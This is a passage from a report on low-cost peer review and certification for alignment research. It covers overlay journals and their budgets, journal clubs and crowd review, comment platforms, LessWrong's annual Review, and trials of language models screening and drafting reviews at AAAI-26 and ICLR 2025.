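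If the editors accept the paper, the authors post the final text as version 3. The journal lists the paper with a link to that version and registers a DOI, a permanent identifier that libraries and citation databases use. If the editors reject the paper, the journal's website doesn't mention it, but the preprint stays public and the authors can submit it to another journal.

The certificate covers only the version that the editors accepted. The authors may later post a new version with another experiment, and a reader who arrives through arXiv will see that one first. The authors can ask the editors to assess it and update the listing, but they don't have to. Barthonnat and Tournoy count the full version history as an advantage, and it lets readers see what changed. An alignment filter that links to a certified paper should still identify the version the reviewers read.

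### Which costs remain

Berthaud, Capelli and colleagues (2014), in *EPISCIENCES*, write that the repository leaves two jobs to an overlay journal: managing the review and copy-editing the text. They put the cost of keeping a paper in HAL, the French national repository, at €14.73, and cite a European study in which managing peer review alone cost most commercial journals around €200 an article.

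Overlay journals therefore save little money on storage and more by dropping other services. Conover, reporting for the American Physical Society in early 2016, found that they typically skipped typesetting and copy-editing. They also have no subscriptions to sell. But somebody still has to find reviewers and chase the late ones, and editors and reviewers still spend hours on each paper, nearly always unpaid.

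Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told Conover that small journals never really account for these hidden expenses. He strongly supported the experiments but doubted they would grow large enough to change publishing. Dan Kulp, who oversaw the society's own journals, expected the model to work in narrow fields. He said a journal that handles thousands of manuscripts a year needs extra staff to track and confirm the reviews.

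### Counting the journals

In *Overlay journals*, Rousi and Laakso (2022) made the most thorough count of these journals so far. They included a journal if it encouraged or required authors to post preprints on an outside repository and kept its final articles on one. Between April 2021 and February 2022 they searched the websites of Episciences and other platforms, Wikipedia, a network of free journals, and Twitter. Two platforms also sent them information.

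A search found 34 overlay journals that were accepting submissions. A directory of open-access journals listed more than 16,000 titles at the time, so overlay journals made up about 0.2% of the total. The search probably missed some that ran on their own websites and never used the word "overlay".

Of the 34 overlay journals, nine were in computer science, nine in mathematics and four in the physical sciences. The four physical sciences journals published 364 papers in 2021, more than the computer science journals (166) and the mathematics journals (about 50) combined. Groups of academics with no formal publisher ran 18 of the 34 journals. None of the journals required a fee from authors or readers, and almost half had started as overlay journals in 2020 or later.

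Nobody seems to have repeated the census. Open Access Directory's *Overlay Journals* gives article numbers only for 2020, and its looser definition includes software journals. The best recent evidence comes from Episciences, which hosted 20 of the 34 journals in the census. It had 45 by the end of 2025, according to *Activity Report 2025* (2026) from CCSD, the French public body that runs the platform. If the other 14 journals in the census are all still running, the total is now about 60, plus any new ones elsewhere.

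### Four journals and their budgets

*Discrete Analysis*, founded by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, costs very little to run. At launch, Scholastica, which provides peer-review software, charged it $10 per submission, and the University of Cambridge covered the bill. The journal publishes around 20 papers a year. In CNRS's *Mathematics overlay journals*, Gowers says that running it for a full year costs less than a typical commercial journal charges to publish one article. For each paper, an editor writes a short introduction, similar to a reviewer abstract, to explain to browsing mathematicians what the result is and why it matters.

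*Épijournal de Géométrie Algébrique* gets about 60 submissions a year and pays to have its papers formatted in a common style. The formatting costs about €8,000 a year for 800 pages, or €400 for a 40-page paper. A French national fund and the University of Lorraine are the main contributors. The €8,000 doesn't include software and support, which Episciences provides free of charge.

The physics journal Quantum lets authors opt out of paying its publication fee. The fee was initially €200, with a reduced rate of €100 and a full waiver for anyone who wanted it. The founders worried that a shortage of funds would tempt the editors to accept more papers, because the journal paid for each submission but earned money only from those it accepted. They responded by publishing all the journal's accounts and looking for other sources of income.

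In 2020 Quantum raised its default fee to €450, mainly because several European research agencies wanted to support the journal but could pay only a standard publication fee, not a donation. Quantum's *Publication charges to update in 2025* announces a further increase to €600. Authors can still choose to pay €100 or nothing, and Quantum's *Payment of the publication fee* confirms that they needn't give a reason.

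Most of the money goes to staff. Quantum spent about €16,000 in 2019 and predicted spending up to €50,000 in 2021, as submissions rose and its part-time assistants worked longer hours. With more than 200 papers a year, €50,000 is at most €250 per paper, close to the €200 that Berthaud and colleagues cite for managing peer review.

The Open Journal of Astrophysics has grown the fastest of the four. It published 17 papers in 2020 and about 200 in 2025. Its editor, Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper, reports that it had published 275 in 2026 by 28 November. In another post, in his *Archive for The Open Journal of Astrophysics* (2026), he estimates that the journal has saved astronomers more than $2 million at a total cost of around $15,000.

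The outlay comes to $24 for each of the 632 papers published by then. The saving is calculated on the assumption that every author would otherwise have paid the $3,200 that a leading competitor charges, and it excludes the value of the volunteers' time. In February 2026 Coles appealed for more editors because rising submissions were straining the board, himself included. A month later he wrote that Maynooth, a small Irish university, should not have to pay alone for a journal that serves astronomers worldwide.

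### One platform for 45 journals

Episciences provides journals with free peer-review software, websites and editorial support, so they don't each have to build their own system. Jean-Pierre Demailly, a French mathematician, devised the project in 2002–2003, and the platform opened in 2013. Committees of researchers decide which journals may join. The researchers who run a journal own its title. Its papers are kept in arXiv, HAL or another repository, so the papers would stay online if Episciences closed.

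Barthonnat and Tournoy list nine staff, including two developers and four people who support the journals. The platform published 742 papers in 2025. Assuming each staff member costs €50,000 a year, staffing would cost about €600 a paper. This is an example of the hidden expenses Ginsparg describes, because French taxpayers cover it through the platform and it doesn't appear in the journals' accounts.

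Core funding comes from three national research organisations and the research ministry. *Episciences* (Tournoy, Barthonnat and colleagues, 2025) also lists project grants, contributions from libraries, and support from universities and KOALA, a German funding consortium, for particular journals.

Since 2025 the platform has also tried to raise €397,250 over three years through SCOSS, an international coalition that finds sponsors for open science services. Crubellier reports in *Strengthening the sustainability of open science* that it reached 20% of this target in the first year, while the activity report gives 17%. She says the platform can't yet afford to develop new production tools. An alignment service could probably use the existing open-source software, but shouldn't count on libraries to fund it quickly.

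### Recommending a paper without publishing it

Peer Community In (PCI) separates certification from publication altogether. Each of its 21 communities covers one discipline. Authors submit a preprint to one of them, and a volunteer called a recommender handles it much as a journal editor would. If the reviews are favourable and the authors make the necessary revisions, the recommender publishes a signed text explaining why the preprint deserves attention.

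The authors can stop there, since the preprint now has a public certificate. They can also publish it for free in PCI's own journal, which takes any recommended preprint, or submit it elsewhere. Peer Community In's *PCI and Peer Community Journal* (2026) counts 123 "PCI-friendly" journals, which have agreed either to accept recommended preprints or to answer the authors within 5 to 10 days. Rousi and Laakso left PCI out of their census because the final version in its journal may not be on an outside repository.

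In 2025 PCI received 521 submissions and recommended 248 preprints. Its accounts, *2025 PCI's finances and article costs*, put the cost at €718 per recommended preprint, or €198 without the salaries that a French research institute donates. Developing and testing the software cost another €142,000, which PCI treats as investment. Including it would raise the cost per recommended preprint to about €1,290. The €301,000 PCI received in cash came from 99 grants, many under €3,000, so losing one sponsor would do little damage.

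| Service | Approximate cost per paper | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Open Journal of Astrophysics | $24 | All labour |
| Épijournal de Géométrie Algébrique | €400 for 40 pages | Platform, editors, reviewers |
| Quantum (2021 forecast) | €250 or less | Editors, reviewers |
| PCI | €718 | Recommenders, reviewers, development |

The differences in the table reflect accounting more than efficiency. The figures for Quantum and PCI are the better starting point for budgeting an alignment service, because they include the cost of the people who keep papers moving through review.

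### Exclusive or not

Machine-learning researchers need conference papers to get jobs, and the main conferences generally don't take work that a journal has already published. An alignment researcher who publishes in an exclusive journal therefore usually loses the chance to present the same work as a paper at one of those conferences. A PCI-style recommendation keeps that option open, provided the conferences treat it as a review, not a publication. PCI opened a community for statistics and machine learning in 2025 that covers deep learning, generative AI and model evaluation, so some alignment researchers could already try this.

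The drawback is that two sets of reviewers may assess the same paper. PCI reduces this duplication through its agreements with journals, but big conferences review thousands of papers on a fixed timetable and would probably not accept outside reviews. The extra review wouldn't be entirely wasted, because many conference reviewers know little about alignment and an alignment service would add a specialist check that they can't provide.

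A non-exclusive certificate may also be worth less to authors. In 2025, PCI made 248 recommendations and its journal published 140 articles. The two figures don't cover exactly the same papers, but they suggest that many authors still want a journal's name on a paper that PCI has already certified. Researchers who cite the conference version may never see the recommendation.

The case for a non-exclusive certificate is strong for experiments on current models, since the researchers who run them have the most to lose from missing a conference. Exclusivity matters much less for long theoretical papers, which conferences seldom accept anyway.

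In 2015, commenters on The Scholarly Kitchen asked whether other journals would reject preprints as already published if an overlay service had selected them without asking the authors. An alignment filter might face the same problem if it assessed a company report or forum post that nobody had submitted. It should label the result as an assessment and attach any DOI to that, so that the authors remain free to publish the work elsewhere.

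### Whether an overlay is a real journal

The comments responded to Robert Harington, who ran publishing at the American Mathematical Society. He admired *Discrete Analysis* but argued that it wasn't a journal. In his view, a journal provides the record that universities and funders use to judge careers. It also contains papers that a publisher has worked on, with features that help readers find and use them and a plan to keep them available. He acknowledged that, as the head of a publishing business, he had an interest in the matter.

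Several readers couldn't see what *Discrete Analysis* lacked as a journal, since it had an editorial board and peer review, and its papers would have DOIs. One commenter proposed a useful test, under which a publication is a journal if its reviewers send substantive criticism to authors, who then revise, and closer to an aggregator if reviewers only help choose which preprints to list. All four publications described above are journals by this test.

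Harington had a stronger case about the publisher's work. Google Scholar stopped indexing Quantum's papers for a time, and the journal had to identify the cause and get it fixed. One scientist said copy-editing ranged from harmless to damaging, while another commenter pointed out that a medical journal must check that drug doses are right. The nearest equivalent to a drug dose in alignment research is probably an experiment's settings, such as the exact model version and the number of attempts an attacker had. A language editor would be unlikely to notice a mistake in these settings, so the journal would need a technical check.

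Evidence from the last decade mostly contradicts Harington on careers. Rousi and Laakso found that Quantum ranked highly in its field by impact factor. The Open Journal of Astrophysics reached the top quarter of its field in one widely used ranking for 2025, although Coles thinks such rankings are silly and found errors in this one. The editors of *Épijournal de Géométrie Algébrique* call it a leading journal in algebraic geometry. They are not neutral, but the journal receives submissions from all over the world.

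### Why the model has stayed small

Overlay journals depend on researchers posting preprints. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists adopted this habit early, and most overlay journals serve them. But the habit also weakens demand for overlay journals, because researchers in these fields can already post a free copy on arXiv and then publish in a famous journal, which gives them prestige and readers free access. Overlay journals save universities and funders money, but authors choose where to submit and may see little of the savings.

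A new journal also has no reputation. Gowers points out that some countries require academics to publish in journals that are on approved lists or have an impact factor, which a new journal can't have. He recommends choosing an editorial board that authors trust and not accepting weaker papers just to fill the journal. This worked for *Discrete Analysis*, but it kept the journal small, and few new journals have a Fields medallist to publicise them.

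Overlay journals that don't charge authors find it hard to pay for growth. Each additional paper at the Open Journal of Astrophysics brings more work but no income, whereas some of Quantum's authors contribute to its assistants' wages. Rousi and Laakso warn that a journal relying on volunteers can be in trouble if one or two key people leave.

Demand may have limits too, judging by submissions to PCI. These rose from 180 in 2021 to 495 in 2023, then to 518 in 2024, according to the Société Française d'Écologie. The 521 for 2025 would mean almost no growth, but PCI itself reports a 17% increase, so the two counts must use different bases.

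None of this should be much of a problem for an alignment journal, because it doesn't need to be large. Arb Research listed about 800 outputs in a year, and the Open Journal of Astrophysics now publishes about a third as many.

### What alignment would need

An overlay journal needs a fixed text to link to. Authors can edit a forum post after publication, so a certificate might apply to text that no reviewer saw. Authors could deposit a copy with Zenodo, a general research repository that Episciences already accepts, which would give each version its own DOI. The forums could also freeze a numbered copy of a post when its author submits it for review.

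An alignment overlay should accept papers from more than one repository. In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, and Coles noted that this would amount to a ban from his journal as well. An overlay that relied on arXiv alone would be bound by all of arXiv's decisions about who may post and what they may post. The overlay should also keep its own copies of everything it certifies. Coles does this so that he could redirect the journal's links to another address if arXiv went offline.

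Finding enough editors and reviewers will be harder. PCI has 2,800 recommenders for 521 submissions a year, more than five per submission. Alignment could never match that ratio, so each editor would have to do more. Suppose a journal receives 150 submissions a year and sends each to two reviewers. If an editor can handle eight papers a year, the journal needs 19 editors. If a reviewer will do three reviews a year, it needs 100 reviewers. Arb Research tracked the papers of only about 120 researchers, so the journal would have to recruit most of a group that size or look outside it. Rejecting half the submissions before review would cut the number of reviewers needed to 50. Coles has seen a large increase in submissions that involve AI, some of them nonsense, so early screening will probably matter more each year.

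Authors also need employers to value the certificate. Many institutions publicly treat a recommended preprint as similar in value to a journal article, according to a paper by PCI's organisers for the European Diamond Capacity Hub (EDCH), which supports journals that are free to authors and readers. PCI has also persuaded 1,250 scientists to pledge to submit at least one preprint and publish it in PCI's journal.

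An alignment service has an easier task in one respect, because a few AI companies, non-profits, university groups and funders make a large share of the field's hiring and grant decisions. Before launch, the organisers could ask ten of them to state in writing that they will count a certified paper when they assess a candidate. If most refuse, the organisers will have learned without much effort that authors have little reason to submit.

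## Keeping volunteers: journal clubs and open comments

Overlay journals and recommendation services depend on people who read papers critically for little or no pay and can stop whenever they like. Doctors have long organised this kind of reading through journal clubs. Biologists have recently built public versions, while other services put a comment box under every paper and left it to readers to comment.

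### How a medical journal club runs

Many clubs are part of a hospital's residency programme, where new doctors train under supervision. In the simplest kind, one member picks a paper and the others read it beforehand. The presenter goes through its aims, methods and conclusions, and the group discusses whether the conclusions follow.

According to *Does journal club membership improve research evidence uptake*, journal club presenters tend to pick a paper at random and repeat its conclusions, because most have never learned to judge a study's quality. The International Centre for Allied Health Evidence responded with a model in which each club names a facilitator, who works with the centre's researchers.

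Other clubs start from a question about a patient, then search for the paper that best answers it. This is closer to real practice but harder. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* cites a study of clubs in obstetrics and gynaecology in which 11 of 55 appraisals missed the most relevant article.

Many clubs also use a checklist. For a drug trial, it might cover whether patients were randomly assigned to get the drug, whether they knew what they were taking, and how many dropped out. The checklist makes members look for problems the authors don't mention. For an alignment experiment, it could include which version of the model the researchers tested, how often they repeated the test, and whether they chose the prompts before seeing any results.

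### What keeps a club going

*Do community medicine residency trainees learn through journal club?*, a study of a club at a Pakistani medical university, counts a club as effective if it has run continuously for more than two years and attracts over half its expected audience. These criteria appear to come from John Sidorov's 1995 survey of American internal medicine residency programmes. The study lists 11 factors associated with success, including a designated leader, compulsory attendance, a structured checklist, a programme of 12 or fewer residents, and free food.

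These are only associations. A director who values the club may also make attendance compulsory and buy the food, so we can't tell which of the three matters. Making attendance compulsory also raises it almost by definition.

A 2008 systematic review by Deenadayalan and colleagues gave similar advice. According to the summary in *The importance of appraising articles and conducting psychiatric journal clubs*, a club needs papers that suit its members, good leadership at each meeting and a clear routine. The evidence for such advice is thin. *Journal Club in Residency Education*, a guide for emergency medicine, drew on 67 relevant articles out of 2,102 and relied on its authors' experience where there were no data.

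Even a club that its organisers consider a success can lose members quickly. *Implementing a successful journal club in an anesthesiology residency program* reports that 35 of 52 available residents came to the first meeting, but only 22 came to the meeting surveyed a year later. If the programme was the same size, attendance had fallen from 67% to 42%.

Alignment researchers who meet in their spare time can't make attendance compulsory, though a fellowship programme could. They can still appoint a leader, keep to a routine, use a checklist and provide lunch.

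### What members learn

Journal clubs seem to improve knowledge more reliably than judgement. *Model for implementation of a modern journal club* describes a randomised trial by Linzer and colleagues in which a club improved doctors' reading habits and knowledge, but not their ability to appraise a paper.

Several smaller studies tested residents before and after they joined a club. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?* describes one in which nine residents met monthly for a year and their knowledge improved. In another, eight residents who attended workshops and a weekly club knew more afterwards and spent more time reading, but read no more articles per week. In a third, 29 members of a quarterly club felt that their skills had improved, though they reported the least improvement in appraising evidence and applying it to patients.

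Trainee doctors would learn a lot in a year without a club, so these studies can't show how much the clubs contributed. A 2011 systematic review by Harris and colleagues reported more encouraging results for appraisal skills, but found no study that measured whether patients benefited.

People running an alignment filter shouldn't treat a year in a reading group as proof that someone can judge papers. If a group publishes its opinions, it should also give its reasons so that readers can check them.

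### Publishing what a club concludes

Most journal clubs don't publish their conclusions, but some do. *Disseminating evidence in medical education* describes the COMSEP Journal Club, which an association of people who teach paediatrics to medical students has run since 2011. Volunteers each review a recent paper in 300 to 350 words, answering four questions: what the researchers asked, how they studied it, what they found, and what it means for the reader's own work. Editors recruit the reviewers, help them choose papers and add a short comment. The club publishes three or four reviews a month.

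The Company of Biologists, a non-profit publisher, launched preLights in 2018. Its volunteers choose preprints that interest them, usually within three months of posting. They summarise the findings, explain why they chose the paper, and ask its authors questions. Sampar and Calò (2025) report in *preLights* that 48% of the volunteers are doctoral students and 46% are postdocs. As with Faculty Opinions, readers can't learn anything about a paper from the absence of a post.

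*Staying ahead of the curve* (Prosée and Brown, 2025) reports that preLights had more than 1,600 posts by June 2025, two-thirds of them with a response from the preprint's authors. The site had passed 1,000 posts by its third anniversary (preLights, 2021). Its average output has since fallen from about 330 posts a year to about 140, even though the publisher employs a community manager to support the volunteers.

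PREreview is a non-profit platform where researchers review preprints alone or in groups. In its live reviews, participants discuss a preprint on a video call and then write a public review together. It also hosts clubs. When it published its *2023 Annual Report*, it had 11 clubs and 810 reviews. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 23 new "champions" trained and supported nearly 800 people that year, and PREreview expects to pass 2,000 reviewers and 4,000 reviews in 2026. That would average two reviews per person, so PREreview probably grows more by recruiting new reviewers than by keeping existing ones active.

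### Crowd review

ASAPbio divides the work into much smaller pieces. In a trial in autumn 2021, it sent a group of volunteers one cell biology preprint a week. They had seven days to comment on as much or as little of it as they liked, and ASAPbio then combined their comments into one public review.

More than 100 people expressed interest in ASAPbio's trial, 31 commented on at least one preprint, and the trial produced 14 reviews. All 11 authors who answered a survey found the feedback useful, and 10 planned to change their papers because of it. But only 29% of the authors ASAPbio approached had agreed to take part, and those who did were probably the most open to criticism. At that rate, an organiser would have to ask three or four authors for each review. An alignment group could avoid this by reviewing public papers without asking permission and inviting the authors to reply.

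Volunteers asked for two weeks instead of one, and ASAPbio has since made the change. Combining the comments also took longer than ASAPbio had hoped. According to Corker's *Peer review in a team*, the programme in 2026 has two crowds, each with about 60 members and three leaders, who choose a preprint every month from March to August and write the combined review. ASAPbio's crowds have reviewed 122 papers since 2021.

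Five to nine members typically contribute to a review, which is 8% to 15% of a crowd of 60. ASAPbio's *Setting up your own crowd preprint review activity* recommends at least 30 to 40 members, which makes sense if most of them won't contribute in any given month. In *Evaluating the ASAPbio Crowd Preprint Review Initiative*, participants said their main obstacles were lack of time and lack of the right expertise. They also asked for more consistent timing.

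### PubMed Commons

Letting readers comment whenever they like takes far less organising. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial of PubMed Commons, which let people comment beneath the entries in PubMed, the NIH's search engine for biomedical papers. Commenters had to use their real names and have at least one paper listed in PubMed.

NCBI, the part of NIH that ran PubMed Commons, announced its closure in *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018). People had commented on only 6,000 of PubMed's 28 million articles. NIH had reviewed the service in 2015 and extended it in the hope that use would grow, but now concluded that participation was too low to justify further investment, particularly as people could comment elsewhere. According to Jefferson and Doshi's *RIP PubMed commons* (2018), an official later told an interviewer that moving the comments to a redesigned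 PubMed would also take considerable effort and money.

The figure of 28 million is a little unfair as a denominator, because it includes decades of old papers that nobody was likely to discuss. The database grew from about 21.5 million records to 27.8 million while the service ran (Farabough 2021, *PubMed Commons*). Even if all the comments had been on the 6.3 million new records, they would have reached only about one in 1,000, so NIH was right that few people used the service.

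Farabough's records also show how little of the activity was discussion:

- The archive holds 7,629 comments on 6,013 articles, and 5,210 of those articles (87%) had only one comment.
- By March 2017 the service had 10,962 members, of whom 1,637 (15%) had ever commented.
- The 20 most active people wrote 2,127 comments, or 28% of the total.

Some of the most active commenters did useful work that was more like cataloguing. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at Oxford, posted 145 corrections to clinical trial registration numbers. Ivan Oransky, who runs the blog Retraction Watch, posted 88 notices of retractions and corrections. Another commenter posted the same advertisement for a set of search tools 111 times.

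Critics of the closure argued that NIH shouldn't judge comments by their number, because a single comment can stop many readers from relying on a flawed paper. Mike Tatham, a biochemist at the University of Dundee, wrote beneath the announcement that signing a criticism takes courage, since the person criticised may later review the critic's papers or grant applications. He had expected the signing rule to reduce the number of comments, but thought it made people more careful.

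Other critics pointed out that the comments appeared where researchers already looked for papers. I think this is the strongest objection to the closure, since a warning on a separate site helps only readers who think to look there. One reader first learned of the service from the notice of its closure.

### PubPeer and anonymous criticism

PubPeer, a discussion site launched in 2012, lets people comment anonymously. By the time PubMed Commons closed, PubPeer had about 54,000 comments, roughly seven times as many as PubMed Commons. According to Jefferson and Doshi, PubPeer suggested that anonymity was one reason for the difference. That is plausible, but PubPeer also didn't require commenters to have published a paper, so the comparison doesn't show how much anonymity mattered.

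Most comments on PubPeer report faults, such as duplicated or altered images. According to the site, anonymity exposed "unexpected levels of research misconduct". Anonymous criticism works well for such faults because anyone can compare two images without knowing who noticed the match. It works less well when the criticism is that an argument about future AI systems is confused, because readers have to work through the argument themselves or guess whether the critic understands the subject.

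Readers also can't use a site that mostly collects faults to decide what to read. A paper with no comments may be sound, or nobody may have checked it. An alignment filter could show such criticism next to the papers it recommends, but would need another way to choose them.

### Comments on preprints

Comments beneath preprints are also rare. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined two servers for biology and medicine. Of the 52,736 preprints posted there in 2020, 7.3% had received a comment by March 2021. The median comment was 43 words long. Among outsiders' comments on a preprint's content, 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, and almost none were offensive.

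Reviews from organised groups were much more thorough. Their median length was 426 words, and 88% summarised the preprint, compared with 10% of outsiders' comments overall. Nearly all included criticism. However, Carneiro and colleagues found only 75 such reviews, and 54 came from one project, so the figures mainly reflect what that project asked its reviewers to write. This is still encouraging, because other organisers can make the same request.

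### LessWrong's annual Review

LessWrong already has plenty of comments, but most readers comment when a post is new. Its annual Review asks them to return to posts from the previous calendar year, after the first excitement has passed. It normally runs through December and January, in three phases:

1. Users nominate posts by voting for them. A post needs at least two positive votes to continue.
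2. For a month, users write reviews explaining how a post has helped them, or what it got wrong.
3. Users vote again on posts with at least one review. LessWrong's moderators treat the result as a strong guide when they choose the year's best posts.

Strong votes use disproportionately more points. Under the instructions in *Are we full of bullshit?*, a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n. A user with the full 500 points can add a total of 99 to posts' scores with 11 votes of strength 9, or 200 with 50 votes of strength 4, so the system rewards people who spread their votes widely.

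The site then multiplies each vote by a factor based on the user's karma, a score that comes from other users' votes. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* puts the multiplier at 8 or 9 for most long-term users and up to 14 for a few. This gives more weight to people with a record on the site, but also to those whose views the community already likes.

The table compares that Review with the following one, reported in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

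| | 2023 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected as the year's best | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |

Nearly 100 people wrote reviews in both years, though nobody required them to. The Review still depends heavily on a few of them. The organiser of the second Review singled out Vanessa Kosoy for keeping it going, and she is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. The same small group may end up volunteering for every new service in the field.

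The Review covers everything on LessWrong. Only about half of the top 50 posts from 2023 concern AI, and the rest include posts on gene editing, veganism and interior decorating. An alignment filter could use the results after separating out the relevant posts. The results are also likely to have gaps, because users nominate what they remember, and a good post that few people read in its first year has little chance of being nominated.

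Users have criticised how the Review handles negative opinions. The first review of a post helps it reach the final vote even if the review is critical, so someone who thinks a post is bad may do better to stay silent. One user suggested labelling critical reviews so that they would not count towards the final vote. Another wanted a separate contest for popular posts that turned out to be wrong.

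LessWrong gives critics some visibility by displaying any critical review with at least 10 karma whenever it features the post being reviewed. The winner for 2023 was a post on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. The page of best posts shows it with a line from John Wentworth's argument against that research. An alignment filter should copy this so that readers see the best objection before they rely on the recommendation.

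In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret also tried reviewing individual posts in more depth. They asked readers of the Alignment Forum to suggest posts and published at least two long reviews, but the project didn't become a regular part of the forum.

### Running a public club for alignment

Groups that already meet are the easiest place to start. If one member of the AISafety.com Reading Group wrote up each of its fortnightly discussions in COMSEP's format, the group would publish 26 short reviews a year without reading anything extra. The writer should record disagreements as well as the majority view, since a reader may share the minority's concerns.

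A new alignment group could use ASAPbio's model but would struggle to recruit as many people. If its members participated at the same rate as ASAPbio's crowds, the group would need about 60 members to get six contributions to a review. Those 60 members would equal half the number of researchers whose papers Arb Research tracked.

If the organiser gave each person a specific job, the group could need fewer members. The organiser might ask one member to check a paper's main proof, another to run the code, and a third to compare the claims with earlier work. If the organiser asks nine people each month and two-thirds of them deliver, the group gets six contributions. With 36 members taking turns, each would have a job only once every four months.

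The schedule should be the same every month. The organiser could announce the paper on the first Monday, collect comments two weeks later, and publish the review by the end of the month. It also helps to run the group for a fixed term, as ASAPbio does with its six-month rounds. Members can then leave at the end without feeling that they are quitting, and the organiser learns early how many people to replace.

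One named person should be responsible for each review, with at least one other leader who can take over. If choosing the paper, reminding people and combining their comments takes eight hours for a monthly review, a volunteer can probably manage it. At that rate, weekly reviews would take over 30 hours a month, and the group would need to pay someone or borrow an employee's time.

Volunteers, especially students looking for jobs, also need something to show for their work. PREreview lists contributors who want credit and adds the review to their profiles on ORCID, a public register of researchers. Others can use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. An alignment group should offer the same choice.

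A leader who rewrites several people's comments as one review also makes it harder for a language model to identify anonymous contributors. Contributors should check the combined review before publication, in case the leader has softened or misunderstood a criticism.

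## Using language models to screen and assess papers

Even a well-organised crowd of volunteers reviews about one paper a month. A language model can read every new paper in a field within a day, for less than a dollar per paper. A filter could use a model to screen out papers with serious errors, to draft assessments, or to judge which papers matter most. There is good evidence that models can find errors, reasonable evidence that they can draft assessments, and weak evidence that they can judge importance.

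### Finding errors

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how a program converted each PDF to text and gave both versions to a language model. The model then went through five stages, each with its own instructions:

1. **Story:** how the paper sets up its problem.
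2. **Presentation:** whether it is clear.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the experiments are sufficient. The model could run Python code to check.
4. **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with Python.
5. **Significance:** how the paper relates to earlier work, with a web search.

The model combined its findings into a draft, checked it for unsupported claims, and revised it. The organisers inspected results from the first 30% of papers before running the system on the rest. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 each, and OpenAI paid. At that price, an alignment filter could screen the roughly 4,000 candidates expected in 2026 for under $4,000.

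To measure how many errors the system caught, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant one error in each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the error.

| Type of planted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught with all the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
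| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages clearly helped. Newer models would probably catch more, though errors planted by a model may differ from the ones researchers make.

The test measured only recall, so it can't show how often the system would flag correct work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the system flags 76% of those but also 10% of the sound papers. It flags 152 bad papers and 80 sound ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. A filter that rejected flagged papers automatically would lose all 80 sound ones. An editor who spent five minutes on each flag could identify those papers in about 19 hours.

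The Alignment Journal plans to use models in roughly this way. Its system will look for errors that an editor can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a failure to address a standard counterargument. Editors will decide what to do about each flag. If the flags prove accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. The organisers admit that this shifts work onto authors and is fair only if the flags are consistently right. They could wait to automate returns until editors have confirmed at least 95 of the last 100 flags.

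They also describe a test at *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found flaws in clinical trials that some human reviewers had missed. The journal tried this only on manuscripts that its editors already expected to accept. The result is encouraging for using models as a final check on good papers, but it provides no evidence about using them to screen weak ones.

### Drafting assessments

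At AAAI-26, a clearly labelled machine review appeared beside at least two human reviews. The machine review gave no score or recommendation. Authors and committee members could rate individual reviews by marking their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned machine reviews and the rest concerned human reviews.

Machine reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

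The survey was voluntary, so these averages may not represent the whole conference. Authors sent only 575 responses about the machine reviews and were more enthusiastic than committee members. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the machine had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

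Respondents also complained that the machine reviews were too long. Biswas and colleagues say a length limit would easily fix this. But a short review has to include the few problems that matter most, and the system had trouble telling these from minor ones.

A trial at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, used models to improve human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two suggested improvements to a review, one merged their lists, one removed inaccurate or petty suggestions, and one formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked feedback that merely repeated the reviewer's words or broke other rules. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After receiving feedback that the paper already reported this, the reviewer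 asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback, and 18,946 received it. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some would have made changes anyway, so the feedback probably prompted about 17 in every 100 to revise. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

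Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They saw only 100 pairs, all from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The figure therefore shows that reviews improve when reviewers adopt most of the suggestions, but most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing.

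The Alignment Journal wants to try similar private feedback, with an editor checking each suggestion before the reviewer sees it. It may also buy specialised machine reports, at about $30 each, if reviewers find them more useful than their own chatbots' output. Reviewers would see the machine report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion. Anyone who writes assessments for an alignment filter should also finish their own before reading a machine report.

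The journal also plans to use language models to suggest reviewers. Existing tools rely heavily on who cites whom, so they can miss an expert in a neighbouring field who studies the same problem under another name. A language model may find such experts, and an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds.

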